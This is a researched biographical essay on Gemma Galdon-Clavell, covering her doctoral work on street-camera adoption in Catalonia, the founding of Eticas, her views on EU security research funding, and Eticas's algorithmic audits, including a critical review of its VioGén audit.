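# Gemma Galdon-Clavell: from surveillance research in Barcelona to Eticas and algorithmic auditing

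## Training in Barcelona and a thesis on street cameras, to 2012

Gemma Galdon-Clavell, born in Mataró, near Barcelona, in 1976, is a Spanish policy analyst who founded Eticas, which began as a research consultancy. She now audits algorithms, examining automated systems, their data and their effects on people for error, bias or harm. Her career started with a much simpler technology, police street cameras, and with questions that also apply to software: whether the technology works, whom it singles out, and who gets to see the records.

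Galdon-Clavell's biographical notes for talks and conferences list a history degree and a master's in public management from the Autonomous University of Barcelona (UAB), then a post at the Transnational Institute, a research and advocacy organisation in Amsterdam. The best first-hand account of the following years is the preface to her doctoral thesis, *Per què la videovigilància?* ("Why video surveillance?"). It confirms that she lived in Amsterdam for three years but does not mention the degrees or the institute.

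Towards the end of that stay she wanted to do academic work and move back to Barcelona. The political scientist Joan Subirats told her about doctoral grants and backed her application for one at UAB's Institute of Government and Public Policy (IGOP). While she waited for applications to open, she worked on cities and security policy with UNITAR, the United Nations Institute for Training and Research, and with the Catalan institute that trains the police. In 2009 she joined Living in Surveillance Societies, a European research network, and got a seat on its management committee. Jordi Borja then offered her work on security, cities and technology at the Open University of Catalonia.

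Galdon-Clavell found her thesis subject through the network, more or less by accident. Its members wanted to know about the situation in southern Europe, and she began with what she calls a small exercise in finding data. This led her into surveillance studies, the academic field that examines how organisations collect personal data and images and use them to watch or sort people.

Sources differ on the date of the thesis. UAB's repository files it under 2011. *Si la videovigilancia es la respuesta, ¿cuál era la pregunta?* (Galdon-Clavell, 2015), an article drawn from the thesis, gives 2012, as do the biographies. The thesis cites a web page that she consulted in December 2011 and reprints an article from a 2012 journal issue, so 2012 is more likely, though the last weeks of 2011 remain possible.

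### Why buy cameras that may not work?

In her thesis, Galdon-Clavell examines which social, economic and political variables lead governments to adopt closed-circuit television (CCTV) as a security policy. CCTV cameras send their images to a fixed set of receivers, in this case mostly police screens. It was puzzling that councils kept buying cameras, and that most of the public approved, when there was still little evidence that cameras cut crime.

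*Per què la videovigilància?* reviews mostly British and North American evaluations, which reached different conclusions. Cameras helped somewhat in isolated car parks and much less in town centres, and they did little to reduce violence. Offences typically fell by around 4%, which Galdon-Clavell considered too little to attribute to the cameras with any confidence. London's Metropolitan Police conceded in 2009 that only one camera in a thousand helped to solve a crime. Spain had a single independent evaluation, of 17 cameras in the centre of Málaga. Police figures for the watched streets fell by only 1.9%, while offences in nearby streets rose by 14.6%, which suggests that some crime had moved there.

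She sets out two hypotheses. The first is that the disciplines that study cameras (surveillance studies, urban sociology and criminology) each explain only part of the subject, and would benefit from drawing on each other and on the study of public policy. The second is that the Spanish case complicates theories that scholars had based largely on Britain and North America.

"Social sorting", a term she takes from the sociologist David Lyon, illustrates the first. An organisation collects personal information, codes it, and uses the codes to put people in categories of worth or risk. Border guards, for instance, then treat people differently depending on their category. On her reading, Lyon objects to sorting when the codes rest on stereotype or prejudice, not to sorting itself.

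She points out that street cameras are an awkward example of this, because the ordinary camera of 2010 did not identify people or search a database. An operator in a control room did the sorting, with little to go on but people's appearance. In the centre of Newcastle, more than a quarter of the incidents in which operators used the cameras between 1993 and 1995 concerned begging, vagrants or "suspicious youths". Urban sociologists describe a similar process called "designing out", in which planners shape a place so that unwanted people stay away. Criminologists speak of "profiling". She complains that researchers in three fields had described much the same exclusion under three names and had hardly drawn on each other's work.

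The core of the thesis is three journal articles. "CCTV in Spain", written with Lohitzune Zuloaga and Armando Romero, covers the law, public opinion and the national spread of cameras. "Local surveillance in a global world" deals with Catalonia. The third, written with the jurist José R. Agustina, concerns the Catalan camera commission and a camera it refused to allow in Barcelona.

### The commission and its archive

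That commission, known by its Catalan initials as CCDVC, made the research possible. In 1996 the Spanish Interior Ministry and the Basque government proposed using cameras against street violence in the Basque Country, and the plan needed a law. The 1997 law required police to get permission before using cameras in public places. Each region was to have a commission, chaired by the president of its high court, to weigh every request against the rights to honour, privacy and one's own image. Police had to destroy recordings within 30 days, with few exceptions, and renew each permit yearly. The commissions are formally advisory, but their negative opinions are binding.

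In much of Spain, little of this was put into practice. When Galdon-Clavell and her colleagues tried to interview commission members, staff at several regional high courts did not know the commission existed. The law also excluded cameras watched by anyone other than a police officer. Barcelona's metro had close to 3,000 cameras when the city's police had 24 pointed at public space.

The Catalan commission, which dates from 1999, began by having the regional government write to every municipality to ask about undeclared cameras. Thirteen cases came to light, of which the commission approved five, refused five and sent three back as incomplete. The cameras that Lleida had put on its main shopping street in 1991 came to light only years later. The commission refused to approve them too, but the mayor would not write off the investment. The commission then gave in because it judged that a bad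 installation was better inside the law than outside it.

From 2002, applicants had to fill in a questionnaire on the number of cameras, the square metres they would cover, the reasons for them and whether they were proportionate to the problem. These forms are the main data of the thesis. The Catalan Interior Department, which keeps the archive, repeatedly refused Galdon-Clavell access, citing the privacy of unnamed third parties, and Spain had no freedom-of-information law at the time. She gained access by the spring of 2010 through personal contacts and persistence, after signing a confidentiality declaration. She reports that the files held no personal data that could have harmed anyone's privacy.

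She went through some 400 commission reports from 2000 to 2010, covering all 72 municipalities that had applied for cameras. In each town she tried to reach the councillor for security, the local police chief and someone from the opposition, and she used press coverage to fix dates. She left out cameras inside public buildings and around the perimeter of historic buildings. She counted requests whether or not the commission had granted them, because she wanted to know why towns sought cameras. Then she compared the applicants with Catalan municipalities as a whole, one variable at a time.

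### What the 72 towns had in common

In Catalonia, 64.4% of the population lived in a municipality that had asked for street cameras. *Per què la videovigilància?* reports the following comparisons.

| Trait of the municipality | Share of all Catalan municipalities | Share of the 72 applicants |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50,000 inhabitants | 2.5% | 26.4% |
| Income per head under €12,000 | 9.8% | 18.1% |
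| More than 3 local police per 1,000 people | 2.7% | 5.6% |
| More than 12% immigrants | 10.5% | 45.9% |
| Less than 4% immigrants | 45.1% | 6.9% |
| Socialist councillor in charge of security | about 30% | almost 64% |

Tourism did not seem to explain which Catalan towns requested street cameras. Of the applicants, 72.2% had fewer than 25 hotel places per 1,000 inhabitants, and towns with more than that were slightly under-represented. A link had first seemed likely because earlier research had noticed that the first street cameras in Britain, France and Germany went up in seaside resorts. Four of the earliest Catalan systems were also in coastal towns, and on a map the later requests seemed to cluster along the coast.

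On the forms, councils often wrote that they needed cameras because they lacked police, yet over 30% of them were well above the Catalan average of 1.5 officers per 1,000 people. One of the most extravagant requests came in 2006 from Masquefa, a town of just over 8,000 people, which wanted to watch 30,000 square metres, but the commission refused.

Galdon-Clavell treats immigration as one of the firmest links in the data and reads it as a sign that cameras respond to diffuse fear more than to measured risk. A critic might be more cautious, partly because the thesis examines one variable at a time and so cannot separate immigration from town size, income or party. The gap for size is larger than the gap for immigration. Towns above 50,000 people appear among the applicants at more than ten times their share of all Catalan municipalities, while towns with many immigrants appear at a little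 over four times theirs. Using all municipalities as the baseline is also a problem, because 77.6% had no police force of their own and the law concerned only cameras watched by police officers, so most were never likely to apply. A comparison among towns with a force would have been fairer and would probably have narrowed several of the gaps.

The party result surprised her most. The Catalan Socialists had never campaigned for cameras, and neither the Spanish nor the Catalan government had paid for any in these 72 towns. Town size may also partly explain this result, if the party governed more of the larger towns.

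### Barcelona, camera by camera

The city's first two cameras went up in 2001 at either end of Carrer Escudellers, in the old centre. One looked onto La Rambla and the other onto a square named after George Orwell. They were supposed to be a pilot. Nobody at city hall could later recall who had proposed them, and the conservative opposition attacked them as a way to save on police. Vandals disabled one within a week, and it stayed out of order until 2006.

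No evaluation followed. The commission asked for data year after year, and the city answered on the renewal forms that there were none. Figures that arrived in 2008 appeared to show a sharp fall, from 1,392 incidents around the Orwell square in 2006 to 792 in 2007 and 489 in the first ten months of 2008. Galdon-Clavell declines to use them because the police had not defined the area they were counting and the series starts five years after the cameras did, leaving no earlier figures for comparison. The same file holds an internal note in which the head of the city police advises against giving the commission data unless strictly necessary, since the commission might interpret them.

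In 2003 the city asked for three more cameras. The commission allowed one at the corner of Carrer Princesa and one on Via Laietana, provided the second stayed off during notified demonstrations. It refused the third, in Plaça Reial, reasoning that people go to that square to enjoy themselves and that their behaviour there reveals cultural, sexual and even religious preferences, which the law protects in public places too. The council appealed and lost. It then requested no new cameras in public space for five years, and new requests also slowed across Catalonia.

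From the summer of 2003 the Barcelona press and the council became preoccupied with rude and disorderly conduct, and at the end of 2005 the city adopted a "civility" ordinance that let police fine people for begging, street prostitution, graffiti and much else. In 2009 a request for cameras on La Rambla cited 18,057 complaints under the ordinance as justification. Only months before, a request for cameras in a square beside a municipal building had cited car bombs. Galdon-Clavell suspects that the refusal of 2003 pushed the council towards civility policy and that the policy's disappointing results brought it back to cameras. She grants that the timing alone does not prove this.

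The 2009 round added sixteen cameras, for a total of twenty. An opinion piece, *The political economy of surveillance in the (wannabe) global city* (Galdon Clavell, 2011), places all sixteen on La Rambla and gives their cost as a little under €10,000 each. (The early papers print the surname without a hyphen.) The thesis places seven on La Rambla and nine elsewhere in the old city, and dates their installation to early 2010. The thesis is the better authority because it follows the application files.

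### A visible answer

In her most direct explanation, also in the opinion piece, Galdon Clavell argues that the cameras were useful because people could see them. A council in political trouble could use them to show voters that somebody was "doing something" about disorder, an idea she takes from the criminologist David Garland. The city could also add a "safe" label to what it sold to tourists, business visitors and investors. If cameras serve these purposes, nobody has much reason to check whether they reduce crime. Pressure from a political party or the camera industry is a poor explanation in Barcelona, because no party had made cameras its cause and the firms that installed them were mostly small family businesses with little to gain from a handful of devices a year.

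The electoral part of her argument explains why politicians install cameras, but it doesn't show that cameras help them politically. By her account, the political career of Joan Clos, the mayor who expanded the system in 2003, was over by the time the cameras and the ordinance were in place, and she expected much the same for Jordi Hereu, the mayor in 2009. The marketing part relies on the cameras' location in streets full of tourists. It doesn't fit the rest of her data well, because most of the towns that wanted cameras had hardly any hotels. She acknowledges that some of these towns may have hoped to become resorts, but she did not test this.

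Her disagreement with the international literature has firmer support. Clive Norris and colleagues had described cameras spreading in four stages, from shops and banks to public infrastructure such as transport, then to small systems in city centres and finally to "ubiquity". *Per què la videovigilància?* shows that in Catalonia the spread paused for several years after one legal refusal, and that public support in Spain fell from 73.2% to 68.3% between 2008 and 2011 as cameras multiplied. Catalan town councils adopted cameras one by one, mostly without the provincial capitals leading, whereas national governments had promoted them in Britain and France.

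It is hard to say how far this applies beyond Catalonia, because the region had an unusually strict commission and the study has no comparable files from a region with a lax one. The forms also record the reasons a council gave to the body whose permission it needed, which may not have been its real reasons for wanting cameras.

Galdon-Clavell, by then at Eticas, returned to the question in 2015 and proposed three hypotheses, none of them about promoting the city: councils can install cameras immediately, officials and the public trust technical fixes, and cameras let a town hall show initiative in a field long reserved for the state.

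## Founding Eticas and working on European research, 2012 to 2021

After her thesis, Galdon-Clavell directed the security policy programme at the Open University of Catalonia and was a researcher in the sociology department of the University of Barcelona. While holding these posts, she helped start Eticas Research and Consulting, a Barcelona firm that studied the legal, social and ethical effects of technology, often as a partner in EU-funded research.

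### Who started the firm, and when

The founding date of 2012 comes from *Dr. Gemma Galdon Clavell*, an article in the promotional business magazine Global Biz Outlook, which describes Eticas as a university spin-off that soon became independent. *Ask for help, find a community, learn from everything*, a FemFounder interview from the COVID-19 pandemic, credits her with seven years of business experience, which suggests a start in about 2013. The strongest outside evidence is from CORDIS, the EU's database of funded research, which lists Eticas Research and Consulting SL, a limited company, in a project that started in January 2014. The company may have joined after that date, because the project changed partners in its first year and the list has no joining dates.

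She probably did not start the firm alone. *Gemma Galdon Clavell*, a 2015 speaker profile from the Berlin conference re:publica, describes her as "a founding partner", as does a profile with the same title on the site of COST TU1203, a European research network. By April 2019, Barcelona Metròpolis (2019), a city council magazine, described her as "founder and director", and later biographies kept that wording. None of these sources names another partner. The re:publica page also calls her "Founder & Research Director" at the top, so the change may just be a simpler way to introduce her.

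Galdon-Clavell told Global Biz Outlook that she left academia without having planned to start a company. By her account, the sociology department where she worked did not welcome her technical insight and saw her knack for attracting money and projects as a threat to the way things were done. It eventually invited her to leave and take a project with her. She said Eticas was at first only a "vessel" for such projects, and that she began to think strategically about it after 2016.

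This is one side of a workplace dispute, and she gave FemFounder a more positive account, in which contracts "started pouring in" once she had her doctorate. Both accounts may be true. She appears to have left the university well after the firm began, because she still signed an academic article from the University of Barcelona in the spring of 2015.

### The foundation

The Eticas Foundation, the group's non-profit side, can be dated from its deed in 2021 or its registration in 2022. Galdon-Clavell, Héctor Carlos Ortega Sánchez and Nour Salih Chami signed the deed before a notary in A Coruña on 16 April 2021 and put up €30,000. *Resolución de 7 de marzo de 2022* (2022), in the Boletín Oficial del Estado, Spain's official gazette, records the deed and enters the "Fundación Eticas Data Society" in the national register, with its seat in Sarria, Galicia, and Galdon-Clavell as president.

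But she had used that title for years. The Eticas Foundation's notice of a conference panel, *Eticas at CPDP talking about smart cities* (2017), describes her as its president, and in 2019 Barcelona Metròpolis said she ran the foundation. The gazette entry does not mention an earlier body, so the foundation's legal form before 2021 is unclear.

The firm sold research and advice. The foundation's registered aims are to study and promote the ethical use of data and technology, and to make the "responsible technology" sector more visible. In an undated welcome message in *Better tech for a better world*, Galdon Clavell lists work with trade unions on the future of jobs, with schools on educational software, and with rights groups on biometrics and migration.

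In practice, the Eticas Foundation and the firm overlapped. The foundation also did work much like the firm's on two EU research projects, TeamAware and pop AI, the second of which dealt with AI tools for law enforcement. Galdon-Clavell told Global Biz Outlook, "We are a foundation, with a consulting branch".

### How a small firm lives from European grants

A firm like Eticas gets European research money by joining a consortium. The European Commission publishes short descriptions of topics it wants researched, and companies, universities and public bodies form consortia to bid for them. The winners divide the work into packages and share the grant. Consortia working on security technology also have to deal with privacy, law and public acceptance, and a small firm of social researchers can offer to do that part.

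ABC4EU, which started in January 2014, was a project of this kind. The Spanish technology company Indra led the work, which aimed to harmonise automated border gates, where a traveller scans a passport and a machine compares the holder's face or fingerprints with the data in it. The partners also built prototypes of a register that records when non-EU nationals enter and leave, and of a fast-track scheme for frequent travellers the authorities had already vetted. They held trials at airports in Portugal and Spain, a Spanish seaport and a Romanian land border.

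Passenger Self Service, a trade publication, reported a total budget of €16.8 million. The EU contributions listed on CORDIS add up to about €12.0 million, of which Eticas received €647,853.74, or 5.4%. Indra received almost three times as much as Eticas, but Eticas received more than the five ministries and police forces in the consortium combined.

CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* describes the project's first work package, which covered legal, social and ethical aspects. Its staff mapped European and national law, studied gates already in use in Europe and a few elsewhere, and reviewed what civil society groups had written about the technology. They also mapped the likely effects on travellers' rights and turned all this into a methodology for the engineers who design gates. The project also trained engineers, and its "ethical and societal review partners" reviewed the other work packages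 as work went on. The passage on these partners does not name them. Eticas was very probably one of them, given its line of work, but it is uncertain who wrote which output.

An ethics partner is in an awkward position because it is paid from the same grant as the engineers whose work it reviews. The consortium's stated reason for attending to ethics and social acceptability was "to ensure the success of the project". An ethics partner also joins after the topic has been set, which for ABC4EU was "Enhancing the workflow and functionalities of Automated Border Control (ABC) gates". It could influence how the gates treated people, but could hardly influence whether there should be more of them.

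Eticas still criticized such systems. In a text on borders, the Eticas Foundation argues that automated crossings "mirror social stratification and inequalities elsewhere", and that the physical border matters less when systems constantly check people's characteristics and risk levels. Galdon-Clavell's thesis had described the same kind of social sorting, but done by camera operators rather than databases. The Schengen border rules require guards to respect human dignity, not to discriminate and to act proportionately. The foundation considers these duties difficult but not impossible to translate into software, and part of Eticas's business was helping companies and institutions do so.

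Galdon-Clavell's academic papers also moved from cameras to data. "(Not so) smart cities?" (2013), in *Science and Public Policy*, is about the drivers and risks of city technology that depends on surveillance. A later paper in *Ethics and Information Technology* covers crime mapping, in which police plot recorded offences to see where they cluster.

According to a later conference biography, Prague Summit's *Gemma Galdon-Clavell*, Eticas had 30 staff by then, and its funders included the Commission, the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights and the Open Society Foundation. The biography also lists Galdon-Clavell as a finalist for the 2017 EU Prize for Women Innovators.

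### Podemos and the data in its app

Podemos, a left-wing Spanish party founded in 2014, relied heavily on apps and online voting. According to some accounts, Galdon-Clavell sat on its executive board from 2014 to 2016 and was responsible for technology, privacy and security. These accounts cite the Barcelona Metròpolis biography, which does not mention the party.

Her activism is easier to confirm. Catalonia Today's *Podem*, a report on a Barcelona rally with Podemos leader Pablo Iglesias at the end of 2014, names her among the local activists, along with Gemma Ubasart. The two are easy to confuse, since both are Catalan specialists in policy or politics and have doctorates from the Autonomous University of Barcelona. Ubasart did sit on the party's Coordination Council, which La Marea's *Gemma Ubasart* describes as more or less its executive.

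Podemos also had a Citizens' Council, and Iglesias's team had won every seat on it that November, according to La Marea's *Iglesias arrasa con 95.000 votos y es elegido secretario general de Podemos*. Galdon-Clavell may have belonged to that council, and later accounts may have mistaken this for a seat on the executive, but this is a guess. Her re:publica profile, from the middle of the supposed term, lists no party post. The executive seat is best treated as unconfirmed.

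In *Podemos y la política de la tecnología*, Galdon Clavell (2015) credits Podemos with making streaming, online voting and Appgree, an app for mass deliberation, part of how a party works. She writes partly as an insider, worrying that candidates' old tweets might come back "to torture us". She also warns the party against assuming that digital participation can replace participation in person. Many local groups had set up booths for in-person voting during the primaries, and she thought this mix of online and in-person voting worked best. She argues that online tools introduce biases that nobody had yet measured, and that a party that knows its members mainly as aggregate data may stop dealing with them as people.

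The warning about Appgree is the most specific part. She says the app could access the location, photos, video, audio and web history on any phone where it was installed, and could share them with third parties for advertising. She also says the company held databases on the political activity of tens of thousands of people registered with Podemos, and would have to give these to the police on request. She does not cite the app's terms or a technical test to support the list of permissions. Her point about the police is harder to dismiss, because it requires only that the data exist and that the police have a lawful order. She asks whether Podemos could lead the way towards apps that don't "cannibalise" data.

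She was equally blunt about an ally abroad, Yanis Varoufakis, then Greece's finance minister. He had proposed that citizens photograph or film shopkeepers who gave no receipt, and she objected that this would institutionalise informing on neighbours.

### Contractor, reviewer, board member

Galdon-Clavell's biographies list several largely unrelated roles together. Eticas was a contractor, meaning a partner that received a share of a grant. She also reviewed research for the funder and sat on the boards of campaigning organisations, which are not part of the Commission.

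The reviewing is part of the European Commission's own ethics review, which is separate from the work of an ethics partner within a project. Under Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme for 2014 to 2020, the review covered all funded activities. Commission slides quote the governing rule that research must comply with ethical principles and with national and EU law, with particular attention to proportionality, privacy and data protection. The Commission recruits outside experts for the review through a public call, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Mechanisms to prevent unethical research and funding* (2021). Later checks and audits can lead the Commission to amend a grant or, in severe cases, to reduce or end it.

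The author's note to *The EU's R&D process* (2021), an article by Galdon-Clavell, calls her "a scientific and ethics expert" for the Commission's research directorate, and the Prague Summit biography uses the same words. The claim is plausible but hard for outsiders to check. When the non-profit AlgorithmWatch asked about the ethics review of ROBORDER, a project on unmanned patrol robots, the EU's research agency would not identify the people involved, citing their "privacy and integrity", according to AlgorithmWatch's *Automation on the Move*.

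In 2015 Galdon-Clavell was on the international advisory board of Privacy International, a campaign group. Later biographies describe her as "on the board" of Privacy International and of a group called Data & Ethics. An advisory board normally has no control over an organisation, so "on the board" may overstate her role at Privacy International.

A March 2026 copy of her Wikipedia article, *Gemma Galdón-Clavell*, calls her "a senior adviser to the European Commission"; a later version leaves this out. The only reference near the phrase links to the COST TU1203 biography, which doesn't contain that title. Someone may have inflated her role as an ethics expert. The evidence supports only the description "outside ethics expert and contractor".

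### The 2021 article on EU research money

She drew on this experience in an April 2021 debate on the website about:intel. In their prompt, *Surveillance R&D*, the organisers noted that EU funding for security-related technology had risen from about €3.8 billion in the 2007–2013 budget to €8 billion in the next, and asked whether civil liberties had any real place in the programme.

Galdon-Clavell answers that the ethics review is sound but comes too late. The Commission drafts its research topics over a long consultation with member states and others. Anyone may comment, but mostly companies and governments have the time, and nobody can tell what happens to a suggestion. The Commission then publishes the topics without a final ethics check. Consortia bid, and reviewers see the projects only after the Commission has picked the winners. If the topic itself was legally doubtful, she argues,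 the process has by then gone too far for reviewers to refuse the project. She proposes reviewing the topics before publication, which could catch those likely to promote mass surveillance or technology that works without people's consent.

She leaves open whether the gap is a "bug" or a "feature". Medical research must meet strict precautions before it begins, while security research is allowed more secrecy and more room to experiment. If the late review is an oversight, the Commission only needs to hold it earlier. If it is deliberate, she wants a public debate about whether a democracy should exempt security technology in this way.

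She cites two controversial projects as evidence. INDECT, which received almost €11 million, aimed to build an intelligent system for observing people in cities, and prompted a debate in the European Parliament in 2009–10. iBorderCtrl received €4.5 million to develop and test a system for detecting lies at the border from tiny facial movements. Patrick Breyer, a German member of the European Parliament, called it "pseudo-scientific security hocus pocus" and sued for access to the project's documents. The article dates his complaint to early 2021, but the case number, T-158/19, shows that it began in 2019. about:intel published a separate piece on the iBorderCtrl challenge a week after hers.

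Two projects show that the Commission funded contentious research, but not that the timing of the review was to blame. The article gives no example of a reviewer who wanted to stop a project and could not, and it does not quote the topic behind either project. The Commission can also end a grant, at least formally, which counts against the claim that rejection comes too late. The standfirst, "European taxpayers likely fund discriminatory technology", goes further than the text, which mentions discrimination only as a possible effect of iBorderCtrl.

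The complaint about topics still holds despite these objections, because the checks that the Parliament's researchers describe apply to projects, not topics. ABC4EU, which she does not mention, would have illustrated it better than either of her examples, because its topic specified automated gates before any ethics partner began work.

The author's note discloses Galdon-Clavell's Commission contracts and her work as an ethics expert, which the article itself never mentions. She had seen the process from both sides, and criticising a funder in public carries some risk for a small firm. But her argument also suits her interests. She calls the review she took part in "a robust mechanism" and finds the fault at an earlier stage, where other people made the decisions. An extra round of ethics review would also mean more work for people in her profession. These interests don't make her wrong about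 the timing, but they are a reason to want evidence from someone the Commission wasn't paying.

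## The turn to auditing algorithms, 2018 to 2024

In its European projects, Eticas mostly advised on systems that engineers were still designing, whereas an audit examines a system already in use. Eticas' *Auditoría Externa de VioGén* (2022) mentions five years of auditing for public and private clients, so the firm's first audits date from about 2017.

These were internal audits, in which a system's owner hires the auditor and provides access to the data, the model and the staff. In 2021 Eticas began a series of audits without the system owners' agreement, which it calls external or adversarial. The terms aren't settled. *Glosario inteligencia artificial* (2022), from the Inter-American Development Bank's fAIr LAC initiative, credits Eticas with a definition of an internal audit as one an institution conducts on itself. That would make Eticas's work for clients external.

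### The method, step by step

Eticas published its first guide to algorithmic auditing in 2021. In *Checklist for AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell (2024) sets out the internal method as a series of steps, with questions for regulators. She wrote it for the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities. Others helped develop the approach, which Clavell, Aumaitre and Calders (2024) defend in a workshop paper. They argue that bias in AI is a social as well as a technical problem and that technical fixes alone won't solve it. Ariane Aumaitre worked at Eticas and Toon Calders at the University of Antwerp.

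The auditor starts with a "model card", a form that records what the system is for, who supplied it, where its data came from, which variables it uses and how people can challenge a result. The auditor also notes which supporting documents exist, such as an impact assessment, and asks why any are missing. The next step is to map how the model fits into the wider software and into the final decision that someone makes. The auditor can draft the map, but the developers have to complete and confirm it.

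The auditor then looks for bias at each stage from data collection to the final decision. Data may record past discrimination, a sample may leave people out, and a variable may be a poor measure of what it stands for. The checklist gives equal weight to how people use the model's output. Staff may accept a score too readily (automation bias) or use it for something the system's designers never intended. The auditor therefore asks what the people supervising the system need to know, how they should interpret its scores, and whether they can step in.

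To test for bias, the auditor has to choose which groups to compare, for instance by sex, age or ethnicity, and then measure how outcomes differ. Galdon Clavell recommends starting with two simple measures:

risk difference = p₁ − p₂

risk ratio = p₁ / p₂

Here p₁ is the share of one group that gets a certain outcome, and p₂ is the share of the other group that gets it. If a hiring tool shortlisted 60 of 200 women and 150 of 300 men, p₁ would be 0.30 and p₂ would be 0.50. The risk difference would be −0.20 and the risk ratio would be 0.60, meaning that the tool shortlisted women at three-fifths of the rate for men.

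That alone doesn't prove the tool is unfair. If only 80 of the women and 200 of the men were qualified, and the tool shortlisted only qualified people, then it picked 75% of the qualified people in each group, and there is no gap by a measure called equal opportunity. Under the checklist, the auditor chooses which measure to use and raises any discrepancy with the developers. The checklist also calls for a public report at the end, a fuller internal report with proposed fixes, and follow-up audits.

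Regulators get a much longer list of questions, most of them under headings that cite articles of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. They include whether the organisation has compared the system with less intrusive options, who is responsible for each stage, and whether the people affected can ask for a human to intervene.

The checklist has no legal force. Galdon-Clavell submitted it in January 2023 as an outside contractor, on a project begun at the initiative of the Spanish data protection authority, and the EDPB published it in June 2024. The EDPB's project page, *AI Auditing*, states that the Board did not produce the document and that the views in it are not necessarily the Board's official position. The GDPR articles it cites are binding, but completing the checklist doesn't prove that an organisation complies with them.

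Galdon Clavell acknowledges that auditing an existing system does not prompt anyone to ask whether it should exist. In 2021 she complained that the EU's ethics reviews came too late to influence what got funded, and audits come even later. The questions about alternatives partly make up for this, although an owner who has already paid for a system has little reason to give answers that count against it.

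### A wellbeing app without data on its users' traits

*Auditing Algorithms* (2020), by Galdon Clavell, Mariano Martín Zamorano, Carlos Castillo, Oliver Smith and Aleksandar Matic, describes an early internal audit of REM!X, an app that gave people personalised wellbeing recommendations. The app came from Telefónica Innovación Alpha, part of the Spanish telecoms group. Smith and Matic worked for Telefónica, so employees of the company that owned the app helped write the published account.

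REM!X did not collect its users' gender, age, race or religion. This followed the principle of data minimisation, under which an organisation should collect no more personal data than it needs. But it made the usual bias tests impossible, because they require knowing which group each user belongs to. Leaving out a trait doesn't prevent bias. A recommendation system can pick up habits that differ between men and women, or between older and younger users, and so treat these groups differently without recording sex or age.

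The auditors had to rely on indirect evidence from five focus groups they held with developers and from user comments in the Google Play store. From this they identified four areas where discrimination was still possible, but they could not measure whether it was happening, or how much. Store comments are also a weak substitute for outcome data, since the people who write them are not a representative sample and a user rarely knows what the app recommended to somebody else.

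Later research suggests that the conflict between privacy and auditing is narrower than this case implies. *Access Denied* (2025), a study of how limited access affects audits, found that data holders could give auditors smaller samples and far fewer variables without changing the results. But comparing groups still requires some information about who is in them, which REM!X lacked. The EDPB checklist suggests a solution. It includes a question about whether the organisation keeps information that isn't needed for training separate and de-identified, so that it can later check the model for bias. The drawback is that somebody has to collect and protect sensitive data that the product doesn't need.

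### Working without the owner's help

Eticas' *Adversarial Algorithmic Auditing Guide* (2023) covers seven methods for external audits. Auditors can read published code, collect a platform's outputs automatically, set up fake accounts or ask users to donate their data. They can also run tests with volunteers, compare a system's predictions with what happened, or interview the people affected.

These methods work best when outsiders can see the output. For an audit of TikTok during the 2022 US midterm elections, Eticas trained nine fake accounts to show different attitudes to migration and analysed 1,620 videos the app recommended to them. The recommendations varied little between accounts and contained almost no political discussion of migration. Nine accounts don't represent TikTok's users, but the auditors could see what the app recommended, while police and prison risk scores are much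 harder for outsiders to obtain.

The guide says external audits can't conclusively assess a whole system, but can find problems and put questions to developers and regulators. It also advises auditors to work with groups that represent the people affected. These partners can help auditors gain access, but may have a stake in the result. Eticas, for example, audited Uber, Bolt and Cabify with Taxi Project, an organisation that works to improve conditions for taxi workers, who compete with those firms.

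### VioGén

VioGén is the Spanish Interior Ministry's system for following up reports of violence by a male partner or ex-partner. It has operated since 2007 throughout Spain except in Catalonia and the Basque Country. When a woman makes a report, a police officer marks 35 risk indicators as present or absent. The software adds up the weighted answers and assigns one of five risk levels: "not appreciated", low, medium, high or extreme. The level determines what police protection she gets. Officers can raise the level but not lower it. In 2021, 45.3% of active cases were rated "not appreciated" and 0.02% were rated extreme.

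The Eticas Foundation published its first report on VioGén in 2018, setting out hypotheses about bias and proposing a way to test them. Eticas also asked the Interior Ministry for information and a meeting, which it got only after a member of parliament intervened. It offered a free, confidential internal audit and suggested using machine learning to make better use of the ministry's historical data. According to Eticas, officials received the ideas well but did not act on them. The ministry also refused to share the original data, as the Catalan Interior Department had at first refused to give Galdon-Clavell the camera files. In 2021 Eticas began an external audit with the Ana Bella Foundation, a network of women who have survived gender violence, and published the results on 8 March 2022.

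Eticas had first offered the ministry its services, which complicates its position as an independent critic. Its report warns against adding machine learning out of public view, which is compatible with its earlier suggestion but changes the emphasis. A confidential audit would not have met the standard in Galdon-Clavell's later checklist that every audit should produce a public document.

The statistical part of the audit used a public record of 1,000 killings by partners or ex-partners, kept by Spain's judicial council. Of these, 475 took place between 2009 and 2019 in regions covered by VioGén, and in 126 the woman had previously gone to the police. The auditors counted the 55 women who had received a protection order as correctly identified (true positives, or TP) and the 71 who had not as missed (false negatives, or FN). That gave:

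sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN) = 55 / (55 + 71) = 0.437

They then compared sensitivity across groups. It was 0.48 for women with children (48 of 100) and about 0.29 for women without (6 of 21), while nationality made little difference. Eticas concludes that women without children "systematically" received lower risk scores, and puts the difference at 44%. The gap is about 19 percentage points, and Eticas's figure comes from dividing that gap by the overall sensitivity. Eticas also calls the difference significant, but a standard test on these counts gives a p-value of about 0.10, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large roughly one time in ten. The result justifies further investigation, but it is weak evidence of a difference because one group had only 21 women.

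A more basic problem is that the record contains no VioGén scores. Judges grant protection orders, and a judge may refuse one to a woman with a high score or grant one to a woman with a low score. The auditors say that their data reflect the whole system, including the judge's decision, but they ignore this in their conclusion about scores. They also use the data to examine a homicide risk scale that the ministry introduced only in 2019, the last year of the period they studied. Because the record covers only women who were killed, it can't show how often VioGén gave a high-risk rating to a woman who then came to no further harm.

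The scale's developers report that it catches 84% of homicide cases and correctly clears 60% of the others. Eticas objects that 73% of the women killed had never reported their partner, so the scale could not have helped them. This underreporting is important, but it isn't an error in the algorithm, which can only score the cases that reach it. Eticas says its results do not call the tool's predictive ability into question.

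The interviews are more persuasive, because they show how women experienced the questionnaire, which the ministry's statistics would miss. Through the Ana Bella Foundation, the auditors reached 31 women who had gone through VioGén between 2019 and 2021. More than 80% described problems with the questionnaire. Many had answered it in shock, just after an assault, and one had an anxiety attack during the questions and went to hospital. Another thought the score set the distance in a restraining order. One migrant woman said officers had told her to go back to her own country, and she had to travel to another city to make her report. If the questionnaire goes wrong in this way, the algorithm will work from bad data however good its weights are. The women all came through one support network, though, and Eticas warns against generalising from them.

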